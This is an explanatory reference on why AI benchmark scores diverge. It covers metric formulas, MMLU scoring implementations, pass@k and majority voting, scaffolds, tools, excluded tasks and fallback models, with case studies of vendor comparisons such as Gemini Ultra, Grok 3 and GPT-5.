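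There is no evidence that researchers chose a formula to get a better score, although one always gives a score at least as high as the other. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) traces F1 of averages back to a 2009 survey of metrics, and Opitz and Burst's list of papers that use it includes one that Opitz co-wrote earlier in 2019. My guess is that most researchers copied whichever formula they met first.

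Both formulas are still in use. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) defines macro F1 as F1 of averages, two years after the warning. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used.

### Three versions of MMLU

One metric name can cover several formulas even on multiple-choice tests, where each question has one correct letter. MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects, is an example.

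A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A scorer can let the model write an answer and read the letter from the text, or it can directly compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the four options.

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how its staff ran the test with three sets of published code:

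- The original code, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest.
- HELM, from Stanford, takes the model's most probable next token out of its whole vocabulary. The model only scores if that token is the correct letter.
- The Harness, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, compares the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

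The three implementations can disagree, as an invented question shows. The correct answer is B, and the model gives a 40% probability to starting its reply with "The", 30% to B, 15% to A, 10% to C and 5% to D. The original code marks the model right because B is the most probable of the four letters. HELM marks it wrong because the model would have written "The". The Harness multiplies each letter's probability by the probability of the answer text that follows it. If the text probability is 1 in 1,000 for B, whose answer is long and oddly worded, and 1 in 100 for A, then A scores 0.0015 and B scores 0.0003, so the Harness also marks the model wrong.

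These were some of the results:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points under the Harness and scored below Falcon-40B, which it beat easily under the other two. But GPT-NeoX-20B, which had scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, gained 7 points, so the Harness wasn't simply stricter.

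The comparison doesn't isolate the formula perfectly, because the prompt wording also differed slightly among the three sets of code, and the Harness seems to have had a tokenization fault that hurt LLaMA models in particular. Still, this is a fairly clear case of unnoticed variation, since Meta's team had adapted the original code, Hugging Face had used a standard package, and neither had an obvious reason to expect a different result. Volunteers then changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model.

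Researchers still disagree about which approach is better. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) argues for using probabilities, because the scorer doesn't have to find the answer in a sentence and gets the same result every time. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) scored written answers instead, because many companies don't let outsiders see their models' probabilities. Hugging Face also worried that comparing only the four answer letters helps weak models too much, since it hides cases where they would have written something irrelevant.

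Evaluations that score answers by probability can also use different formulas. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains that raw probabilities can favour short answers, because each extra token lowers the probability of the complete answer. One correction divides the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length. For example, a 10-character answer with a log-probability of −6 ranks above a 30-character answer with −9, but dividing by the number of characters gives −0.6 and −0.3, which reverses the ranking. Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the answer would have without the question.

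The problem persists with newer models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. On one of them, Google's Gemma-4 got 86.6% when scored by probability and 45.7% when scored by written answer, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 got 59.2% and 85.9%. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the scoring method.

There is also no standard way to convert one kind of score into the other. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested a Qwen model on MMLU in three reasonable ways and got 75.2% to 77.2%. A fourth method gave 21.1%. It used the probability of the answer letter at the start of a chat reply, where this model didn't reliably put the letter. The gap between this method's score and the score from reading written answers was 56 points for the Qwen model, 12.6 for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model.

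### Finding the answer in the text

A scorer that uses written answers needs a rule for finding the answer, and here the test can hold the outputs exactly fixed. Verma saved one model's replies to 1,319 school maths problems and applied three rules to them:

| Rule | Marked correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Take the number after a required marker | 1,159 | 87.87% |
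| Look for phrases such as "answer is", or a closing equals sign | 720 | 54.59% |

The marker rule missed some replies that gave the final value elsewhere, and the phrase rule sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. None of the three rules is right for every set of replies, so it is sensible to compare a rule's results with a sample graded by hand.

Once the scorer has found an answer, it still needs a rule for what counts as a match. Berriche and colleagues report a cybersecurity model that scored 0.3% when its whole reply had to match the reference answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to. The benchmark reports both figures and a third, without identifying a main score. Partial credit can reduce such differences without removing them. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, rewrote correct answers to DROP, a reading test, using other valid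 spellings and date and time formats. DROP's exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%, and its word-overlap score, which gives partial credit, fell to 77.2%. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for the exact-match drop runs from 36 to 92 points, but even a 36-point drop is large.

Even "accuracy" can have two formulas. In one task that Berriche and colleagues audited, the benchmark's code dropped unreadable answers from the denominator. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. Its accuracy was therefore 100%, but it would have been 0.2% if unreadable answers had counted as wrong. Neither figure is a good measure of what the model knows. With a standardised prompt and scoring method, the model scored 70.9%.

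### When the code departs from the definition

In the cases so far, a careful reader could have asked which rule the evaluator used. Asking doesn't help if the evaluator names one rule and the code applies another.

*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) examined a benchmark in six languages for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service messages. The benchmark's original evaluation reported four matching rules, including "partial match", which was meant to give credit when a system marked only part of the right text or marked too much. But the code located each predicted text by searching for an exact copy, which made a partial overlap almost impossible. The partial-match and exact-match scores were identical in all 24 blocks of results. The benchmark effectively had three rules, which could be discovered only by reading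 the code.

This was almost certainly a mistake. A working partial-match rule could only have raised scores above exact match, so the fault only lowered the tested systems' scores.

A default in the same benchmark's answer key was less harmless. Two people had labelled nearly every message. When they disagreed and no third person intervened, the software kept the first annotator's version 98.7% of the time, and no published description mentioned this. Kulshreshtha and colleagues scored the two annotators' labels as if they were the outputs of two systems. Against the benchmark's key, the first annotator scored 91.6 and the second 88.8. Against an independent expert's key, they scored 86.7 and 86.8, so the first annotator's lead disappeared. The effect on AI models could be smaller, but it would presumably favour any model that marked the boundaries of names and numbers as the first annotator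 did.

Berriche and colleagues found a similar mismatch between one benchmark's instructions and its code. The instructions required models to put a severity rating for a software flaw on the last line of the reply, but the code took the last rating anywhere in the reply. The two rules gave different results in 30.4% of the cases where at least one of them found a rating. Across the eight benchmarks they examined, 44 of 72 settings could not be reproduced from the documentation alone.

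Publishing code helps only if readers know which part of it computes the metric. In the Hugging Face thread *MMLU reproducibility issue* (August 2023), a user complained that averaging the subject scores did not give the MMLU figure on the leaderboard. Staff replied that the figure was a simple average and pointed to the code for the web page that displayed it.

### Which choices look deliberate

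None of the cases above shows selective calculation. The variation in BLEU, macro F1 and MMLU seems to come from people using different code without comparing it, and the partial-match fault helped nobody. By contrast, *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, knowingly changed its rule after looking at the replies. It first accepted only a letter inside a required tag and later also accepted less tidy formats. But it disclosed the reason and calculated both scores, so readers can see the effect of the change.

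Google's launch of Gemini Ultra comes closer to selective calculation. Mai and Liang note that a company blog post compared Gemini's MMLU score of 90.04% with the score of OpenAI's GPT-4. Google had used a special method in which the model wrote out its reasoning, while GPT-4 was tested with the ordinary method of showing the model five solved examples. With the ordinary method, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. The special method produces new outputs, so Google wasn't rescoring fixed ones. Without internal records, one can't say whether Google chose the method because it put Gemini ahead.

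Mai and Liang tested 25 models with prompts as uniform as they could make them and compared the scores with the developers' figures. All eight closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored lower than reported, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, 13 scored slightly higher than reported.

The pattern among the closed models looks suspicious, but it also has an innocent explanation. Developers know which prompts suit their own models, while Stanford used nearly the same prompt for every model and had to adapt it for Anthropic's. Because anyone can download an open model and rerun the test, its developers may also have had a reason to stay close to the standard method.

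## Counting attempts: one try, best of many, or majority vote

Google's special method for Gemini Ultra gave the model 32 attempts at each MMLU question. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. An evaluator who collects several answers then needs a rule for turning them into one result, and six rules are common:

| Measure | What counts | Does the answer key pick the attempt? | Could a user get the same result? |
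|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) | The only attempt is right | No | Yes |
| Average over repeated runs | Share of all attempts that are right | No | Yes, as the typical result of one try |
| pass@k | At least one of k attempts is right | Yes | Only with some other way to recognise a right answer |
| Success on all k attempts | Every attempt is right | No | Yes, it measures reliability |
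| Majority vote (cons@k or maj@k) | The most common of k answers is right | No | Yes, at k times the cost |
| Best-of-n | The answer that a scoring model prefers is right | No | Yes, with the same scoring model |

Single-attempt accuracy and the average over repeated runs estimate the same quantity, but the average is less noisy. Evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, 8 to 32 times and average the results, according to Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently. When Epoch varied the prompt and settings for one model, the model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeating the test with nothing changed produced a similar spread.

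Pass@k differs from single-try and majority-vote scores because it uses the answer key to choose among samples as well as to grade them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe it as letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k samples. They measured the oracle's effect with Codex-S, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short programming problems. With one sample per problem, the model solved 37.7%. With 100 samples per problem, choosing the one with the model's highest confidence (average log-probability per token) solved 44.5%, and choosing one that passed the tests solved 77.5%. A user who had no tests and chose by confidence would therefore get about 7 of the 40 extra percentage points.

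Many programmers do have tests, though, and Chen and colleagues argue that drawing many samples roughly imitates how people write, test and fix code. Pass@k also seems fair for a mathematician with a proof checker. It is much less so for somebody asking a medical question, who can't tell which of 100 answers is right. (An attacker can usually see whether an attack worked, so attempt budgets matter a great deal in attack testing, and a company that publishes the best of several model versions is also letting the answer key choose.)

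### At least one success

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p and all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. A model that solves a task half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 3% chance of succeeding in all five.

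This formula works for one task at a time and gives the wrong answer if p is a benchmark's average score. Chen and colleagues print three sample problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt, an average of 36%. With p = 0.36 and k = 100, the formula gives almost 100%. Applied to each problem separately, it gives nearly 100% for two of them and 39% for the hardest, which averages 80%. On the full set, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they aren't if the model sees how its earlier ones went.

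Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. They could make k attempts and see whether any succeeds, but that is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With five attempts, two successes and k = 3, there are C(5, 3) = 10 possible groups of three. Only C(3, 3) = 1 of them consists entirely of failures, so the estimate is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. In the ten-task example from the start of this reference, three tasks had two successes in five. Pass@3 for the whole test is therefore (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 67%, compared with 52% for the average attempt.

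Putting the observed success rate of 2/5 into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. This is the chance of at least one success in three draws from the five attempts if each attempt is put back after it is drawn, so the same failure can come up more than once. This shortcut gives too low a figure on average, but the error shrinks as n grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches the 2021 estimator but gives pass@10 as about 0.94 for 50 successes in 200 attempts, which is the shortcut's result (0.944). The estimator gives 0.948, so the difference hardly matters with 200 attempts.

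The temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, matters more. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since variety helps when only one attempt has to succeed. An evaluator who tunes the temperature separately for pass@1 and pass@100 is reporting results from two different configurations.

### Majority votes

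Voting needs no answer key, but it doesn't always help. Take a question with two possible answers, which the model gets right 60% of the time. A majority of five votes is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Majority voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation shows that voting lowers accuracy to 32%. Voting moves the result on each question towards the answer the model gives most often.

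With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes if the rest are split among different wrong answers. In the ten-task example, a task with two right answers in five counts as correct if the three wrong answers all differ, and as incorrect if they agree. The majority-vote score could therefore be anything from 40% to 70%, and it can't be calculated from a record of passes and failures alone. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or letters, which makes it awkward for essays.

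OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the o1 reasoning model, shows how the method of counting attempts changes scores on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong US high-school students. On the 2024 exams, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring model ranked 1,000 attempts. The announcement labels these scores clearly, but it labels those of the older GPT-4o less clearly. The text gives GPT-4o an average of 12%, while the appendix lists 9.3% for one attempt and 13.4% for a majority vote among 64.

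The ranking can change too. On GPQA Diamond, o1 beat its preview version by 77.3% to 73.3% with single attempts. With a majority vote over 64 attempts, the preview scored 78.3% and o1 78.0%, which is effectively a tie on a test of 198 questions.

OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. With the 50 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000, it would have scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The contest's tests determine which submissions succeed, so this scoring is much closer to pass@k than to a majority vote.

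### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

*Gemini* (2023), the Gemini Team's technical report, describes a more complicated vote behind Gemini Ultra's MMLU score in December 2023. The model answered each question 32 times with reasoning. If enough of those answers agreed, the most common one counted. Otherwise, the model's single most likely answer, given without reasoning, counted. Google set the required level of agreement using separate validation questions, which is good practice.

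| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, after five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned answers, plain vote | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| The report's headline comparison | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 also led under the plain vote, so Gemini's lead depended on the rule for falling back on an answer given without reasoning, not just on the 32 attempts. The same rule raised Gemini's score above 89.8%, the benchmark's estimate of human expert performance, which supported Google's claim that Gemini was the first model to reach that level.

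The main results table prints the five-example scores directly below the headline ones, so none of this was hidden, but the introduction mentions only the score above 90%. The method uses no answer key, so a user could in principle copy it, though few people ask a question 32 times.

The report's comparison on MMMU, a test with questions about images, is harder to defend. The introduction gives Gemini Ultra's score as 62.4%, more than 5 points above the previous best model. That score comes from a majority vote among 32 answers, while the previous best, 56.8% for a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, comes from a single answer. With one answer each, the lead was 2.6 points. Google also wrote that Gemini beat the earlier result in five of six subject areas, but with single answers it did so in four. The scoring methods are labeled in the tables here too, but not in the introduction.

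### The Grok 3 chart

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a public argument with OpenAI staff over the same issue in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that its new model had scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, which had come out a week earlier, and labelled the figure cons@64. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* sets out the scores behind the argument:

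| Model | One attempt | 64 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | Not given |

Grok 3 scored 6.7 points higher than o3-mini when its majority vote over 64 attempts was compared with o3-mini's single attempts, but 9.3 points lower when both models had one attempt.

LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reprints posts from both sides of the dispute. Boris Power of OpenAI wrote that the Grok team had incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals" and that o3-mini was better on every eval. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called this completely wrong and replied, "We just used the same method you guys used".

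Babuschkin was right about the drawing style. OpenAI's launch charts for o1 and for o3-mini (2025) also used shading to show the result of 64 votes. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a December 2024 AI newsletter article, called the meaning of the shading a commonly missed detail.

But as Data Phoenix points out, OpenAI's o3-mini chart used majority voting for o1, the older model, to show that o3-mini could beat it without voting. OpenAI's published figures for the 2024 AIME fit this account: o3-mini (high) scored 83.6%, while o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt and 83.3% with 64 votes. Voting made OpenAI's new model look less impressive, whereas in xAI's comparison it helped the model xAI was launching. The exam in xAI's comparison was so recent that a 64-vote score for o3-mini may not have existed yet, though xAI could have produced one.

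Power overstated his case as well. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok 3 mini in its ordinary mode beat o3-mini (high) on the 2024 AIME, GPQA and a programming test. Giving each model one attempt also doesn't make the comparison fully equal, because a reasoning model set to high effort can write far more before it answers. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* complained that nobody outside the companies knew what each model's answers had cost to produce.

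xAI disclosed the 64 votes, so this was not concealment. It was an unequal comparison that favoured the company making it, and there is no public evidence of whether anyone at xAI intended it to mislead. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* put both figures for o4-mini in one sentence, 99.5% with one attempt and 100% with a vote among eight, which is about as clear as a label can be.

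### Labels in 2026

Release tables from 2026 often label an effort setting or a number of agents instead of a number of votes. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 with results at maximum effort, averaged over five trials, according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. The average is a less noisy version of pass@1, so it gives the model no advantage. For BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' documents separates one agent from several working together:

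| Model | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |

Several copies of the older Opus 4.8 did slightly better than one copy of Mythos 5. The same table lists 84.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with no label, so readers can't tell which column the score belongs in.

xAI's table for Grok 4.6, from August, attaches an effort setting to each model. Owen (2026), in *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line*, points out that xAI ran its own model at "high" while its rivals' scores came from "max". That mismatch works against xAI. So does a footnote quoted in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026), which explains that xAI used the best self-reported or public score for each rival. Seven of the ten winning scores in the table belonged to competitors. However, xAI did not rerun the rival models under the same conditions,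 as Clubic's *Grok 4.6 s'invite à la table d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic* notes, and "max" at one company need not involve the same amount of computing as "max" at another.

### When extra attempts are fair

Companies can reasonably reply that extra attempts are part of what they sell. xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy, which uses several agents on each problem, in July 2025. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reported that it scored 44.4% on that 2,500-question academic test, against 38.6% for ordinary Grok 4 with tools. A customer who pays for Heavy gets the system that earned the higher score, so omitting that score would understate what xAI can offer. Such products were fairly common by 2026. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review*, for example, listed GPT-5.5 Pro, which works in parallel, at six times the price of GPT-5.5.

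This defence applies to claims about what the product can do. It supports a claim that one system is better than another only if every system compared is allowed the same number of attempts at the same cost. It also fails for pass@k if the customer can't identify the right answer among the k attempts.

Equal attempts and equal cost can point to different winners. Suppose a cheap model answers two-choice questions correctly 60% of the time for 10 cents each, and an expensive one 65% of the time for 50 cents:

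| Comparison | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 60% | 65% |
| Five votes each | 68% | 76% |
| 50 cents each | 68% (five votes) | 65% (one attempt) |

The expensive model scores higher when both models get the same number of attempts, but lower when both get the same budget. When prices differ this much, no single row is enough to decide which model is better, and a company that shows only one row is choosing which model looks better. François Chollet, co-founder of the group behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, accepts that companies may use different settings if they clearly report the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

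Plotting scores against cost avoids choosing a single budget. OpenAI did this for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi observed that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models reached similar maximum scores in most of the graphs, but OpenAI's reached any given score for much less money. He added that OpenAI had, as usual, selected the graphs to some extent, and that the one it listed first was the most extreme.

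## What exactly was tested: scaffolds, tools, limits and missing tasks

Two scores may not be comparable even when they come from the same number of attempts at the same cost. Even on a simple test, the score depends on the prompt and on whose computers run the model. On a more complicated test, it also depends on the scaffold, the tools and the limits on time and tokens.

### From the model to the score

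GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test, is one of the simplest benchmarks. Its questions and answer options are fixed, but the evaluator still has to write the instructions around them and set the temperature. Epoch AI found four different prompts in four published sets of code for running the test, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. In its own runs with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, scores varied by six percentage points, but that is only about 12 questions and isn't statistically significant. For a modern reasoning model on a benchmark this simple, the wording of the prompt probably doesn't matter much.

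The scaffold matters much more when the model has to work through a task in many steps. It controls, for example, what to keep once the record of the work gets too long, and when to retry. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of 500 software repairs, Epoch found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A typical switch may matter less. For comparison, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 beat its predecessor, o3, by 5.8 points on this benchmark.

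Limits on time and tokens can also change a comparison. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A one-hour limit would presumably cut off many of the older model's runs and widen the gap.

The request then goes through an interface to a provider, the company whose computers run the model. Anyone can host an open model, so a popular one has many providers. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, kept everything else the same and averaged four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model, and more for newer models than for established ones. The causes were mostly mundane:

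- Some providers rejected requests because too many were arriving.
- Some returned empty answers or cut them off early.
- Some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for this test, and several providers had lower limits.
- Amazon's service did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

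(Hardware matters too, but Epoch describes the effect of splitting a model differently across chips as small.)

The effect of these faults on the score depends on how the evaluator counts them. Suppose a model would get 80% on a working connection, and the provider returns errors on a tenth of the questions even after retries. Counting errors as failures gives 72%, which fairly describes what the provider's customers get but understates the model's ability. Epoch counted errors this way to compare providers, but for its public benchmark results it normally reruns the test until no errors remain.

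Even the interface can make a large difference. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point gap on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own interface and the standard one that most providers support. MiniMax has a commercial reason to make its own interface look good, and Epoch relays the figure without having measured it. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. If MiniMax's figure is anywhere near right, an evaluator who uses the standard interface for every model, which sounds like the fairest approach, could badly handicap one of them. (A company's app and its developer interface can also have different safeguards, which matters for refusal rates.)

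### Tools on Humanity's Last Exam

In mid-2026, companies were quoting scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the 2,500-question academic test, that came from quite different set-ups. Singh, in *Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos*, put three of them side by side, with a warning that they may not be comparable:

| System | Score | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos | 64.7% | With tools |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | With tools |
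| Sakana AI's Fugu | 50.0% | "Text-only" |

Mythos leads Fugu by 14.7 points here. But *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives Mythos Preview 64.7% with tools and 56.8% without. If "text-only" means that Fugu had no tools, the gap without tools is 6.8 points. The label could also mean that Sakana left out the questions with images, and then the two scores would also have different denominators.

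The label "with tools" is also imprecise. Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code, with a budget of up to 3 million tokens per question. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts for looked-up answers, and marked confirmed cases as incorrect. A company that allowed less searching, or didn't block anything, could use the same label.

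Scores without tools are better evidence of what a model knows and can work out, while scores with tools are closer to what a user gets. The size of a model's lead can depend on which score a company reports. According to Vellum, a company that sells AI development software, Claude Fable 5.1 led both of its predecessors by 3 points without tools, but only 1.4 points separated all three models when they used tools.

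Fugu raises a further problem because it directs several companies' models, sending each task to whichever seems best suited. Singh reports that the Ultra version scored 95.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 94.6% for Mythos Preview, a lead of less than two questions. To show that the coordination helps, Sakana would need to compare Fugu with the best single model it uses, ideally at the same cost.

The comparison also depends on which version of the rival model is used. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests working at a command line, Fugu Ultra (82.1%) and GLM-5.2 (82.7%) both beat Mythos Preview (80.4%). The newer Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, according to R&D World.

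### Missing tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gave GPT-5 a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, with a note that it had left out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions did not reliably pass on its computers. A score of 74.9% on the other 477 means about 357.3 solved tasks. (The fraction suggests an average over several runs, though neither of the two notes on the score mentions one.) The missing tasks leave this much room:

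| Treatment of the 23 tasks | Working | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 357.3 of 477 | 74.9% |
| All failed | 357.3 of 500 | 71.5% |
| All passed | 380.3 of 500 | 76.1% |

Both extremes are unlikely, but a rival that scored 74% on all 500 tasks could be ahead of GPT-5 or behind it. The comparison with o3 is safer. OpenAI's note also covers o3's 69.1%, or about 329.6 solved tasks. Even if o3 had passed all 23 missing tasks and GPT-5 had failed them all, GPT-5 would still lead by 71.5% to 70.5%.

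This looks like a disclosed choice rather than cherry-picking. OpenAI excluded 23 tasks because their known solutions failed on its machines, a criterion that doesn't depend on GPT-5's performance. It listed them all so that others could rerun the comparison. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes such exclusions as fairly common. Epoch leaves out 16 tasks, and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, then fixed the problems and used all 500 for later releases. Scores reported under this benchmark's name therefore use four different denominators.

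OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt about checking its solutions thoroughly, and reported that the same prompt did not help o3. That is reasonable if OpenAI searched equally hard for a prompt that suited o3, but readers can't check whether it did.

OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve, and reports faults in the tests that grade the answers. Restoring the 23 missing tasks would not have fixed these faults.

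### When an older model answers

In 2026, evaluators encountered a new kind of missing task. Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos, with stricter cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

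Suppose the safeguards step in on 10 of 100 tasks. Fable solves 72 of the other 90, and the older model solves 5 of the 10. There are at least three ways to score this, and testers have used all three on Fable models:

| Rule | Working | Score | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the older model's answers | 77 of 100 | 77% | Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| Count blocked tasks as failures | 72 of 100 | 72% | Fable 5 on AutomationBench |
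| Leave blocked tasks out | 72 of 90 | 80% | Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam |

The first rule measures the product as a customer would experience it, and the second measures how often Fable itself delivers an answer. The third comes closest to measuring the underlying model's ability, though only on tasks the safeguards allow. R&D World attributes the difference between Fable 5's 84.3% and Mythos 5's 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to the switch to the older model partway through tasks.

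A score can come entirely from a model other than the one being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The article's chart shows a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it announced a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work that gives partial credit, but the two scores came from different task sets and effort settings. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model stepped in. OpenAI ran Astra at the "xhigh" effort setting, while Fable's score came from its maximum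 setting.

The nine tasks probably can't reverse Astra's lead, even though their 7.4% share of the test is larger than the lead. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives the previous Astra 59.3%, and OpenAI put the new one 5.2 points higher. If all these figures use the same scoring, the new Astra got about 64.5% and Fable about 59%. Giving Fable full credit on all nine tasks would raise it to about 62%, and giving it zero would lower it to about 55%, so Astra would lead by about 2.5 to 10 points. Scoring both models on the 113 tasks they share would be a better comparison, but the published totals aren't enough to calculate it.

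### What the autumn 2026 releases disclosed

Four companies released models in the first days of September 2026, and each model has a published score on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark: 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) traced where the numbers in the companies' comparison tables came from.

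Google was the most specific about its sources. Its methodology document states that scores for other companies' models were reported by those companies unless it notes otherwise, and it names the leaderboards used for particular benchmarks. Meta disclosed that its comparison scores came from its own tests, official leaderboards or other companies' announcements, and named the leaderboard behind its DeepSWE comparison. Marie had to infer OpenAI's sources. One row of OpenAI's table repeats four figures from Anthropic's table (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3) and adds one of Google's, which is strong evidence that OpenAI copied them.

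Copying a published score can be fairer than rerunning a rival's model in an unfamiliar scaffold. Marie's objection is to the asymmetry, since the new model may get a fresh test with the newest scaffold and the highest effort setting while its rivals keep older scores from weaker ones. Readers also can't assume that two companies mean the same thing by a benchmark's name:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
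|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

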